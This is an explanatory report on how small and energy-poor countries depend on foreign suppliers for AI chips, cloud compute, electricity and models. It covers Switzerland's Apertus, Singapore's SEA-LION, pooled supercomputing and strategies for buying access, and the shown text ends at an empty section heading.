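# How Small and Energy-Poor States Depend on Others for AI Compute and Power

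## What AI requires of a country, and who supplies it

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches most people as software, such as a chatbot or a translation service, but it runs on specialised chips in data centres, large buildings that use a lot of electricity. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. All other countries depend on foreign suppliers to some degree, and the dependence is greatest in those with few people or little spare electricity. Their governments have to decide what to build, what to rent, and whether to let foreign firms put data centres on their land. They also have to negotiate limits on dangerous AI with their suppliers' home governments.

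### Small states and energy-poor states

A small state is a country with fewer than ten million people, the threshold used by the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations. An energy-poor state is a country of any size that lacks the spare, affordable electricity or the grid capacity to run large data centres. Many countries meet only one of these definitions.

Singapore is both small and energy-poor. It has about six million people, no rivers worth damming and little land for solar farms, and it makes nearly all its electricity from imported gas. Its government paused the construction of new data centres for a time to spare the grid, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. Iceland and Paraguay are small but not energy-poor. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people and generates more electricity per head than any other country, although aluminium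 smelters take most of it. Paraguay has under seven million people and half of the Itaipú dam, one of the largest hydroelectric plants in the world, and it sells much of its share of the power to Brazil. Nigeria is energy-poor but large, with more than 200 million people and a national grid that delivers only about five gigawatts. Brazil is neither small nor energy-poor, and renewable sources supply 88% of its electricity, according to the Brookings commentary *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026).

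A country can also become energy-poor by hosting data centres. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures that put data centres at about 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024 and possibly above 3% by 2030. Brookings puts the share at 20% in Ireland, a small state that courted American technology firms for decades, and some Irish cities have stopped new data centres until 2028.

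### From chip to application

All this equipment provides compute, the processing capacity used to create and run AI models. Compute depends on a long chain of suppliers.

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. No small state fabricates leading AI chips or is likely to, but some have firms that supply parts of the process. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries take part in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine of them, while production in Switzerland supplies one. Liu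 and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor production in a country establishes government control by itself, so a niche like this gives a state less bargaining power than it appears to.

Electricity is the part of the AI supply chain that a few small states can sell. A state that lacks it can import the finished computation instead. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders, so Singapore's position is difficult but not hopeless.

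A small state can offer land, permits, trained staff, predictable courts and good cables for a data centre, the building where the chips run. Singapore has more than 70 data centres and more than 25 undersea cables, according to *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Small states can rarely pay the billions of dollars that a large site costs, so the owner is usually foreign and may also hold much of the control.

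Most users rent time on chips rather than buy them. They rent from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its own data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of that market, and the United States accounts for an estimated 87% of the world's cloud exports, according to the World Bank. Small states have cloud companies too, such as Exoscale in Switzerland, but a provider needs very many customers to pay for hardware that ages quickly, and a home market of a few million people has too few.

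A country also needs a model, the trained system that produces the answers. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost an estimated $100 million or more. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in the database charted up to August 2026 in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Only a handful of countries can develop competitive frontier models, and most governments that want a national model adapt an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which indexes government projects. A small state can supply researchers and data in its own languages. Singapore's state research agency built its MERaLiON model with Microsoft.

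Applications are the easiest link in the AI supply chain for a small country to build. Estonia, with 1.4 million people, has a national strategy for using AI in government and cyber defence. But an application needs a model every time someone uses it, so a country that is strong only in applications depends on continued access to foreign models. An AI developer quoted by RSIS asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?"

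Large countries do not control the whole AI supply chain either. In a February 2026 paper on AI sovereignty, Brookings judged full self-sufficiency infeasible for almost any country. Small states control fewer parts of the chain, so they have less to trade for the parts they lack.

### Training and inference

Training creates a model and takes thousands of the newest chips, wired closely together, for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer each user request. A single request needs far less hardware, often of an older kind.

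Training and inference end up in different places. Ten experts from cloud companies, policy and research explained why to Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) for the University of Oxford study *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Few customers train large models, so a provider gains by putting its best chips in a few very large sites. The first big group of these customers was in the United States, so providers put the sites there. Developers who later appeared elsewhere could usually send their training jobs to the United States without much loss of speed, so the sites stayed concentrated there. Inference is more sensitive to distance. A voice assistant feels slow if the server is an ocean away, and moving data costs money, so providers spread inference hardware closer to users.

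Distance matters to some people who train models. A June 2025 New York Times report, republished by the NZ Herald, describes Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages on rented machines outside Africa. Its staff cram their work into the morning because connections are faster while most American programmers are asleep.

A small state with no training compute has no part in making frontier models. If it has no inference compute, it can still use them, but each request crosses a border and falls under another state's law. Inference also takes more compute than it did at the time of those interviews, because recent models reason at length before they answer. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) point out in *AI Compute Sovereignty* that much of these models' progress came from using more compute for inference. A government that planned to serve its population with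 a few old chips would now have to reconsider.

### The Oxford census

Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first attempt to map where this hardware is located. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer pages of six cloud providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They listed every cloud region, which is a cluster of linked data centres near a named city, and noted which of five Nvidia GPUs customers could rent there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs, including 27 regions in China and 22 in the United States.

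They then grouped countries by their best chip. They counted the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2023 as fit for training, and the V100 of 2017 as fit mainly for inference. The right-hand column below applies the ten-million line to their country list.

| Group | What its members host | Members in October 2023 | Small states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 chips, fit for training | 15, besides the US and China | Ireland, Singapore; Israel is on the line |
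| Compute South | V100 chips only, fit for inference | 13 | Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | No public cloud GPUs | All other countries | All the rest, including Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Qatar, which host cloud regions without GPUs |

Small states had nine of the 101 GPU regions, counting Israel's one. Five were in Singapore, and only China and the United States had more. Sweden, which is often listed as a small state but has slightly more than ten million people, was in the Compute North.

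The grouping reflects an argument that hosting chips gives a government power over AI. Developers have to bring their models and data to the chips, and the government there can set conditions. A Compute North country could demand an audit before training begins. A Compute South country could decide which systems run on local machines, though it has little say in how developers build them. A Compute Desert country has no such control. Lehdonvirta and colleagues expect rich Desert countries to make up for this with money or diplomacy, but see few prospects for poor ones.

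The map shows which types of chip a region offers but not how many, so a site with a few dozen H100s looks the same as one with tens of thousands. None of the ten experts would give quantities, though they generally agreed that counting chips would widen the American lead. The map also leaves out Google's own AI chips, private clusters and government machines. The omission of government machines matters a good deal for small states. Finland is in the Compute Desert, yet the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, which EU governments built jointly, has 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's rival AMD. Norway is also in the Desert, despite its hydropower.

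Hawkins and colleagues repeated the exercise with data from the end of 2024, adding three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine companies cover about 70% of the market. Their paper is the source of the often-quoted number of countries that host AI compute, but the quoted figure varies. The New York Times gave 32, as did Brookings and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The technology magazine ITPro gave 33 in *So much for data sovereignty*. The consultancy Deloitte cites the same paper for a figure of 34.

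The accounts differ even though they use the same data. The Times counted 87 hubs run by American firms, 39 by Chinese firms and 6 by European firms, for a total of 132, which matches ITPro's. The most likely causes of the gap are a change between drafts of the paper or a different rule for what counts as a country. Leaving out Hong Kong, which the 2023 census listed separately from mainland China, could explain it, but that should also have lowered the number of countries with training-level chips, since Hong Kong already had A100s in 2023. ITPro and Deloitte both give that number as 24. None of the published accounts explains the gap, but it matters little because every version leaves more than 150 countries with no hubs.

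In 2023 Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a GPU region. In the later count, Brazil is the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Either providers withdrew old chips or the researchers stopped counting them. In both cases, a country that relies on ageing hardware can disappear from the count even if its data centres remain.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now collects such data automatically and sorts chips into tiers by whether they can train, adapt or only run models. The data still don't show how many chips there are. Six large providers increased their number of cloud regions by 7% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026). The countries it highlights for growth, Mexico, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, all have well over ten million people.

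### Who owns the compute now

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated, although hosting has spread a little. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Brookings, about 75% of the 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States, while Africa and Latin America together have about 3% of AI compute. Using Epoch AI's data for July 2026, Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that even China has only three of the 60 largest AI data centres, finished or under construction.

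Deloitte predicts that companies from outside the United States and China will manage about 20% of AI compute by 2030, double their present share, as governments spend on their own systems. Epoch AI's ownership figures do not yet show this shift. Most of the national projects that Deloitte lists belong to large or rich economies such as Japan, Canada and Saudi Arabia, so a small state could still own no compute even if global ownership became somewhat less concentrated.

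### Voice in international agreements

An international safety agreement is a commitment among governments, binding or not, meant to limit severe harm from AI. Brookings describes the countries of the Global South as "rule-takers" in AI governance and says that fewer than 10% of governance frameworks originate there. That label runs several things together. A state's voice in such agreements has four parts, and a state can have some of them without the others:

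- A seat, meaning that the state is in the room when governments negotiate. No small state belongs to the G7, the club of large rich democracies that has written some of the early AI principles.
- A hand in the agenda, meaning that it can put a subject up for discussion or draft text that others work from. Singapore and Rwanda did something like this when they launched an AI Playbook for the Forum of Small States.
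- A free vote, meaning that it can vote, sign or refuse as its own government prefers, without fear that a supplier will punish it. This is the hardest part to observe, because a government that expects trouble may change its vote before anyone threatens it.
- An effect on the result, meaning that the final text, or the way states apply it, would have been different without that state. Every member of the UN General Assembly has a seat and a vote, and many resolutions would read the same if a given small state had stayed at home.

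Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that a nation's computational power equals, "to an extent, its political power". Their reasoning concerns the rules a government can enforce on its own territory, so of the four parts of voice it bears mainly on the effect on the result. A state with no training site has nothing to inspect or withhold. The reasoning does not explain why such a state would lose its seat. Dependence on a foreign supplier threatens the free vote, and can do so even in a country with many data centres if the chips, operator and models all come from the same place.

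## The case for building capacity, alone or with other states

A government that owns chips and trains its own model has at least one AI system that no foreign company can switch off by closing an account. Policymakers use the term sovereign AI for a government's effort to bring some part of AI, such as data, compute, models or rules, under national control. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a paper by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts 184 such projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one known project in January 2023. Two small states, Paraguay and Uruguay, were among the countries that joined the list in 2026.

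### Why a small state might build

The most urgent argument for building capacity is security of supply. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, point out that the vendor of a rented model can raise its price, alter it or suspend it without warning. A model on a government's own machines can keep working in a crisis, even with no outside connection. Several members of this group have a stake in the question because they led the Swiss and Singaporean projects described below, though the paper does not favour either buying or building. Their argument gained support when Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide after an American export order in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, treat the withdrawal as proof that foreign access can be revoked.

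When a country hosts and manages its own computers, its ministries' records also stay under the jurisdiction of its own courts, whereas a foreign cloud may expose them to foreign surveillance law. Lu and colleagues add that a general-purpose model may answer a legal question as though the user lived in a larger country, because most of its training text came from there. Building a system locally does not by itself make its answers reliable. New York City spent more than $600,000 on its own legal chatbot, then shut it down because it gave unreliable advice.

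The market is least likely to meet a small state's needs in language. Few companies will pay to collect text in Lao or Romansh for a few million customers or fewer. AI Singapore, the public programme behind the SEA-LION models, could not find good tests for Lao and Khmer and had to write its own. Political disagreements can also lead a state to build its own models. South Korea is not a small state, but *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces part of its national effort to an answer from GPT-4, which described the Dokdo islets as disputed with Japan. The South Korean government does not accept that there is a dispute.

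Waiting to build capacity also leaves a country short of skills, a problem Lu and colleagues call "capability debt." Chips get cheaper, but engineers learn to train models mainly by running jobs that fail, and a country without that experience finds it harder to catch up each year. Lu and colleagues recommend small pilot runs to keep the option of building capacity open. According to RSIS, Singapore has put more than S$1 billion (about US$785 million) into a national strategy that aims to triple its AI workforce to 15,000.

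The economic and diplomatic arguments have weaker support. Fees for a bought service go abroad, whereas the owner of a national model could charge companies for using it. Switzerland, though, gives its model away, so any profit has to come from the firms that build on it. Lu and colleagues also expect domestic capability to improve a country's bargaining position with suppliers and neighbours. RSIS similarly claims that the more deeply a small state embeds itself in the AI supply chain, the more a larger power would lose by coercing it. For Singapore, RSIS cites investments, including more than US$850 million from Google and S$12 billion from Amazon's cloud business. These are evidence that companies want to invest in Singapore, but not that it has ever won a concession from one of them.

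Chip sellers make the most sweeping version of the case. In November 2023 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". The remark is quoted by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a report from Stanford HAI. They put Nvidia's sales to sovereign projects at roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, and found 25 countries where the company had led or supported what it calls AI factories: ready-made data centres with chips, networking and software in one package. Nvidia also has a strategic reason to court governments. Its largest customers, the American cloud companies, are designing chips of their own. None of this makes Huang wrong, but writers with no chips to sell usually claim less. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, for example, accept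 in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) that security, economic value, language and influence over international rules are all legitimate aims, and still warn that national projects can end as stranded investment. (Several large technology companies give money to their institution, Brookings.)

### Switzerland: Alps and Apertus

Switzerland, with about nine million people, has gone further than almost any other small state. In September 2024 the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano inaugurated Alps, a general research machine built around 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, placed it eighth in June 2025. In *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, CSCS presented Alps as a protection for Swiss digital sovereignty during a worldwide shortage of such computing. CSCS had ordered early, and three years after it agreed its price, Nvidia's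 chips cost twice as much, according to *Merlin-7*, an article from PSI, another Swiss research institute. A government placing its first order now would not get the earlier price. The centre's director estimated that keeping Alps running would cost 15 to 20 million Swiss francs, presumably per year (Euronews, 2024).

The arrival of Alps prompted the decision to build a model. CSCS and the two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. They used only public data, and they published the code and the data recipe along with the weights, which very few developers do.

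*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final run for the larger model took about three months on up to 4,096 chips and used more than six million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Several problems came up first. The shared disks fed the 63 terabytes of training data to the chips at an uneven speed until the engineers moved the data to flash storage. One mathematical function in the model would not compile with some versions of the software, so CSCS staff wrote a replacement and then made it about 20% faster. At one point the project's web crawling looked so much like a cyberattack that outside internet providers raised alerts. The Swiss team now has the experience that Lu and colleagues have in mind when they discuss capability debt.

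The Swiss team had help from Nvidia and from HPE, the American manufacturer of Alps, and both companies supplied co-authors for the paper. The training code is adapted from Nvidia's own and runs on software packages that Nvidia maintains. The team's claim to have trained Apertus from scratch refers only to the model's weights.

The Apertus project has not published a single figure for its cost. Lu and colleagues list a final-run cost of $5.6 million for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, or $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the Apertus run would have cost about $12 million. Lu and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments and failed attempts raise total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. According to the launch announcement from Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that helped to fund the project, CSCS contributed more than ten million GPU-hours for Apertus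 and related research models, which fits that range. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, set aside 20 million francs for salaries and other costs from 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*.

Electricity was a very small part of the cost. Alps drew 7.1 megawatts in its TOP500 test, about two-thirds of a kilowatt per chip, so the final run would have used about four gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. Even Nigeria's grid delivers that much in under an hour. An energy-poor state with a reliable supply could therefore power the training of a model this size, but it would have more trouble finding the chips and engineers.

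The Swiss model Apertus is useful but well behind the best models. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, who judged that it was about two years behind the leading American models when it launched. In the project's own tests, the original 70-billion-parameter version did much worse than open-weight models of similar size, above all in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Some early users called it unusable. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can read images and take in four times as much text at once. The Zurich agency Liip found that its answers had improved but has still not used it in a client's product.

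Translation has gone better. The canton of Ticino now translates sensitive documents among Italian, German, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages with an in-house system built on Apertus, which keeps the data under the canton's control, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. CNAS reports that the version adapted for Ticino translates confidential documents better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. A Basel news outlet uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Users worldwide have downloaded the model more than four million times, but the project's community manager could name only about 70 outside deployments.

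### Singapore: SEA-LION

Singapore started earlier and changed course. It decided to build its own models in late 2022, around the release of ChatGPT, mainly to learn how. The first SEA-LION models, released in late 2023, were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. AI Singapore trained them from scratch because the licence for the best available open model, Meta's first Llama, barred commercial use.

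Within about a year, training a model from scratch no longer made sense. Companies had begun to release strong models under looser licences, and the leading developers were using more training data than a government team could legally obtain. So for versions 2 and 3, AI Singapore further trained foreign open-weight models on Southeast Asian text. Version 3 reached 70 billion parameters. Users in the region then reported that they could not afford to run a model that large, and AI Singapore reduced version 4 to 27 billion.

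Llama-SEA-LION is built on Meta's Llama and Gemma-SEA-LION on Google's Gemma. CNAS also lists Singapore among the countries that build on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and AI Singapore has made a version based on Apertus. Building on existing models brings very large savings, as the figures from Lu and colleagues and from Coles and colleagues show. The last column uses the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour for all three models and covers only the listed training run.

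| Model | Starting point | Chips | GPU-hours | Rough compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | None | Up to 4,096 | Over 6 million | $12 million |
| Llama-SEA-LION v3 70B | Meta's Llama | 192 | About 76,000 | $150,000 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION 9B | Google's Gemma | 8 | 1,350 | $2,700 |

The smallest of these runs cost less than a good laptop, so the Singaporean team was limited by data, not compute. Material on rural farming or the lives of migrant workers did not exist online, so the team collected it through field interviews. Synthetic text was cheap, but people had to check it by hand. Copyright holders raised their prices after lawsuits against AI companies made the news.

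Singapore gave up knowledge of, and control over, what went into the base model. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that his team chose Apertus for one version because it is among the few truly open models, which matters to researchers who need to know exactly what data a model has seen. Singapore can now build on an American, a Chinese or a Swiss base model. That is a fair amount of independence for a country of its size, and most of it comes from others' decisions to publish their models.

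### Pooling

A state that cannot afford a supercomputer like Alps can buy a share of one. In Europe, the EU and participating governments split the cost of supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC paid about half the cost of LUMI, in Finland, and controls about half of its computing time. A group of countries that includes Estonia, Iceland, Denmark and Norway paid the rest and divides the other half of the time according to what each contributed. EuroHPC distributes its own part through open calls, so a research team in Malta can apply on the same terms as one in Germany.

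One per cent of LUMI is about 120 chips, or about a million GPU-hours a year if the machine runs continuously. That would cover a dozen adaptations on the scale of SEA-LION version 3, while training a model like Apertus would take almost six years. The comparison is loose because LUMI's AMD chips are not equivalent to Nvidia's. Pooling of this kind suits a country that wants to adapt models. To train one from scratch, the members would have to agree on one common project and give it most of their computing time. This is not easy even within Switzerland, where Apertus takes up a large part of the public computing time and its team admits that people argue about the allocation.

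Open calls put the smallest members at a disadvantage because they favor teams that already know how to write a strong proposal and use the computing hours, and those teams are mostly in larger countries. A guaranteed national share avoids this, but the country has to pay for it.

Pooling outside Europe is newer and smaller. The University of Cape Town is setting up the African Compute Initiative with a grant of about $4.2 million, and hopes to serve 300 users at five or more institutions by the initiative's third year. It plans to draw some of the power from solar panels. SEA-LION has also become a shared project. Partners in Thailand and Indonesia, neither of which is a small state, helped collect data and train models, and have since made local variants.

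The *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore and Rwanda presented at the United Nations in September 2024, is the best-known joint document. (Rwanda has about 14 million people, but the Forum applied its ten-million limit when it began in 1992, and some members have since outgrown it.) RSIS describes the Playbook as a compilation of members' AI strategies. Yew and colleagues read it as a redefinition of sovereignty, in which a small state gains control by pooling demand and talent in coalitions rather than by isolating itself. That is a sensible idea, but sharing strategies does not give members any chips. The Forum's 108 members are spread over every continent and have different languages and laws, so running a shared machine would be much harder for them than it has been for the countries around the Baltic.

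### How much dependence remains

None of these projects comes near the frontier, and catching up gets more expensive each year. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on a 2024 study, estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If that rate had held since GPT-4, which cost $100 million or more, a leading model in 2026 would cost roughly $800 million to $4 billion. According to CNAS, about two-thirds of the models that governments have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters. By comparison, Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

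The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability, by contrast, falls over time. Lu and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3 cost about a tenth as much to train as earlier models of its class, and conclude that a government might reasonably buy now and build in a few years. A small state can therefore stay somewhat behind the frontier for a roughly stable price. Whether that price is worth paying depends on the use. A two-year-old level of ability may be worth a lot for translating permits but very little for defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest models.

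States that follow the frontier still need foreign suppliers. The CNAS *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), published in April and updated in August, covers government-backed infrastructure, model and data projects outside the United States and China. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and about half disclose an American one. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that name a base model, 14 use Llama. CNAS concludes that a national data centre moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

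The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the two versions. This could reflect growing independence or just less disclosure, since a project can list no partner and still run on Nvidia chips. The index also gives a small university cluster the same weight as a national programme, although ten governments account for roughly 90% of the disclosed spending. Outside that group, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. Even wealthy states can depend on foreign partners. In the United Arab Emirates, a borderline small state with slightly more than ten million people, Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud runs on Oracle's platform and Nvidia's chips.

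Meinhardt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after reviewing the sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and many smaller firms. They found that the five large companies' products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A country that takes Nvidia's whole package gets a working system quickly, but its programmers would have to rewrite much of their code to move to AMD or Intel. Smaller national providers rely on the same chips. Sovereignty products do keep sensitive data in the country and give some local developers their first access to GPUs. Stanford HAI takes money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google, which makes their criticism of those companies' marketing more persuasive.

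Yew and colleagues use oil as a precedent. In the twentieth century, American and British companies signed concessions with Middle Eastern governments that gave them exclusive rights over land and some of the control over territory that normally belongs to a state. Yew and colleagues place a 1942 Esso map beside a 2024 Nvidia map of its sovereign AI projects. They warn that companies that sell sovereignty as a product also get to define it, and may quietly take something out of the country, such as data, while appearing to bring something in.

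Yew and colleagues admit that the comparison between AI companies and oil companies is imperfect, because oil companies came for a resource that was already there, while AI companies bring theirs with them. This difference puts small states at a disadvantage. Oil producers eventually nationalised their fields, and the oil kept its value, but a government that took over a foreign-built data centre would own chips that become outdated within a few years. The paper's recommendation that governments measure how much technology actually passes into local hands is more useful than the comparison. By that measure, the Swiss and Singaporean teams, who can now train or adapt a model themselves, have gained more than a country that buys a finished AI factory and hires the seller to run it.

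### The builders' replies

The builders accept most of this but dispute the conclusion. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says in the release announcement from CSCS (2026) that the model "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". He wants to offer something that organisations can inspect and build on. Teo concedes that full openness rules out some training data and that performance suffers. The builders think a weaker model that a canton can run on its own machines is worth having if the canton uses it for the right tasks. Their best evidence so far is Ticino's migration office.

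Countries that buy Nvidia chips instead of renting American models still depend on an American company, but they have more time to respond if they are cut off. Installed chips keep working after Nvidia stops selling to a country, whereas access to a rented model can end the same day. The loss of Nvidia would be felt over years, as the hardware aged, which would give a government time to find another supplier. This holds only if the machines and their software can run without Nvidia's help, and the Swiss team needed Nvidia's engineers and code even when relations were friendly. It also doesn't help a country that is still waiting for its chips, as Kazakhstan did for a long time because American export controls held up its first supercomputer.

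The objection Lu and colleagues find hardest to answer is that people may not use a national model. According to a survey they cite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 88% of the business market for access to language models, and a national model has to attract people who already know those products. Lu and colleagues advise governments to avoid fields where commercial providers dominate and to concentrate on those where trust, local knowledge or a neglected language matters more. Neither Switzerland nor Singapore requires its agencies to use the national model, and both use commercial ones for everyday work. Lu and colleagues advise governments with little money or few experts to adapt an existing open model instead of training one from scratch.

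## The case for buying access and managing the risk

A government can also rent the best foreign models instead of training its own, and spend its money on putting them to use in schools, hospitals and tax offices. Most small states already do this, more by default than by decision, and advocates of buying think they should do it deliberately. The government's job is then to choose suppliers, negotiate terms and keep a fallback.

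### Why buying can beat building

A country gains nothing from an AI model until an organisation such as a clinic or customs office uses it. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), therefore concludes that states will fall behind mainly by failing to deploy the AI they can already get. The paper defines sovereignty as having real choices. On that definition, a country that refuses the best foreign systems to keep control can end up less sovereign, because its firms and ministries have worse tools than everyone else's. The paper cites Estonia, which has built AI into the core of its education system, as a country developing the skills to use AI widely.

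The evidence for the claim about deployment is thin. Song and colleagues study six countries (Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, France, India and Brazil), all with at least ten million people, though the Emirates are only just above that number. The case studies describe strategies but do not measure whether wide adoption made anyone richer or safer. Staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all sell what the paper recommends buying, advised on it.

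The falling cost of AI is better documented. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, even without better chips. At that rate, matching a model's ability three years later would take about a twentieth as much compute. This supports the view of Lu and colleagues that a government might reasonably buy now and build in a few years.

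Woodward and Rogoyski judge that, for a state with few resources, a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model.

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), took a similar line in July, after the American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. In a written answer to a member of parliament, it accepted that frontier models help with advanced research and cybersecurity, but said that these uses make up a small proportion of demand and that capable models are already available for most others. The member had also asked how large a lag behind the frontier Singapore could accept, and the ministry gave no figure.

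A use's share of AI demand is a poor guide to its importance. Cybersecurity may account for few of a country's AI requests but a large part of its possible losses. Woodward and Rogoyski think older models are good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, but they still expect a lasting gap between attackers' and defenders' models to favour the attackers.

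### Managed interdependence

Managed interdependence means accepting foreign supply while limiting the harm that any one supplier could do by withdrawing it. Tanner and colleagues recommend it to almost every country, including the United States and China. They want governments to go through the AI supply chain part by part and ask four questions about each:

- If this part failed, would it hold up everything else?
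- Could the government improve its position within about three to five years?
- Are there real alternatives to the present supplier?
- Where dependence is unavoidable, can rules, extra suppliers or technical design reduce the exposure?

Chips are critical, one company dominates their design, and no small state will change that in five years. A small state can, however, hold spares and avoid software that runs on only one make of chip. A tax office's chatbot carries less risk, because its failure would be a nuisance and several companies could supply a replacement. The government could also improve its position at the next contract renewal by insisting on the right to move its data elsewhere.

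Song and colleagues distinguish two ways of depending on a foreign supplier. In "taker" dependence, a government adopts a finished system that its own staff cannot change or audit. In "maker" dependence, it negotiates joint development or a transfer of technology. Their examples of makers are Brazil and India, whose markets are large enough to interest any supplier. A small state has to do more to attract suppliers. Song and colleagues suggest that it combine the demand of all its ministries, publish forecasts of how much compute it will need over one, three and five years, and join its neighbours in negotiating with suppliers.

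### The layered strategy and its cost

Woodward and Rogoyski go further than most advocates of buying access by roughly estimating the cost of the protection a buyer needs. The costs below are order-of-magnitude figures based on their reading of other people's estimates.

| Layer | What the state obtains | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees | Promises from the supplier state about when and how it may restrict service | No price given |
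| Control of inference | Machines under national control that run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and audit powers | Control of national data and the legal right to inspect systems in use | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
| Adapted national models | Open-weight models with further training for local languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model |
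| Evaluation staff | People who can test, run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The items in the table together cost less than one frontier model, but the costs do not fall with population. If evaluation staff cost $20 million a year, Singapore would pay a little over $3 per resident, Estonia about $14 and Iceland more than $50. The smallest states therefore have the strongest reason to share a team, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooling.

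For everyday protection, they advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different supplier states, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. The state should store the model's weights at home, because a download site can close as easily as a rented service, and should regularly practise switching critical work to this model. In June 2026, the United States similarly told its national-security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

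A reserve needs machines large enough to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for its Kimi K3 model. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that rate, 64 chips would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. Even Iceland could afford that, although serving a whole government would take many more chips, plus spares and staff.

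The greatest burden of buying access may be political. Woodward and Rogoyski want supplier states to publish their criteria for access restrictions, consult allies before imposing them, exempt some users and offer remedies. A government that asks for this may have to make foreign policy concessions. The United Arab Emirates secured American computing on terms that include limits on its cooperation with China.

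Money does not buy such a guarantee either. Britain has public supercomputers, an institute that tests frontier models and a national model on the way, but its users lost access in June 2026 along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining exposure for a country as well equipped as Britain is mostly diplomatic.

### A model for dividing the budget

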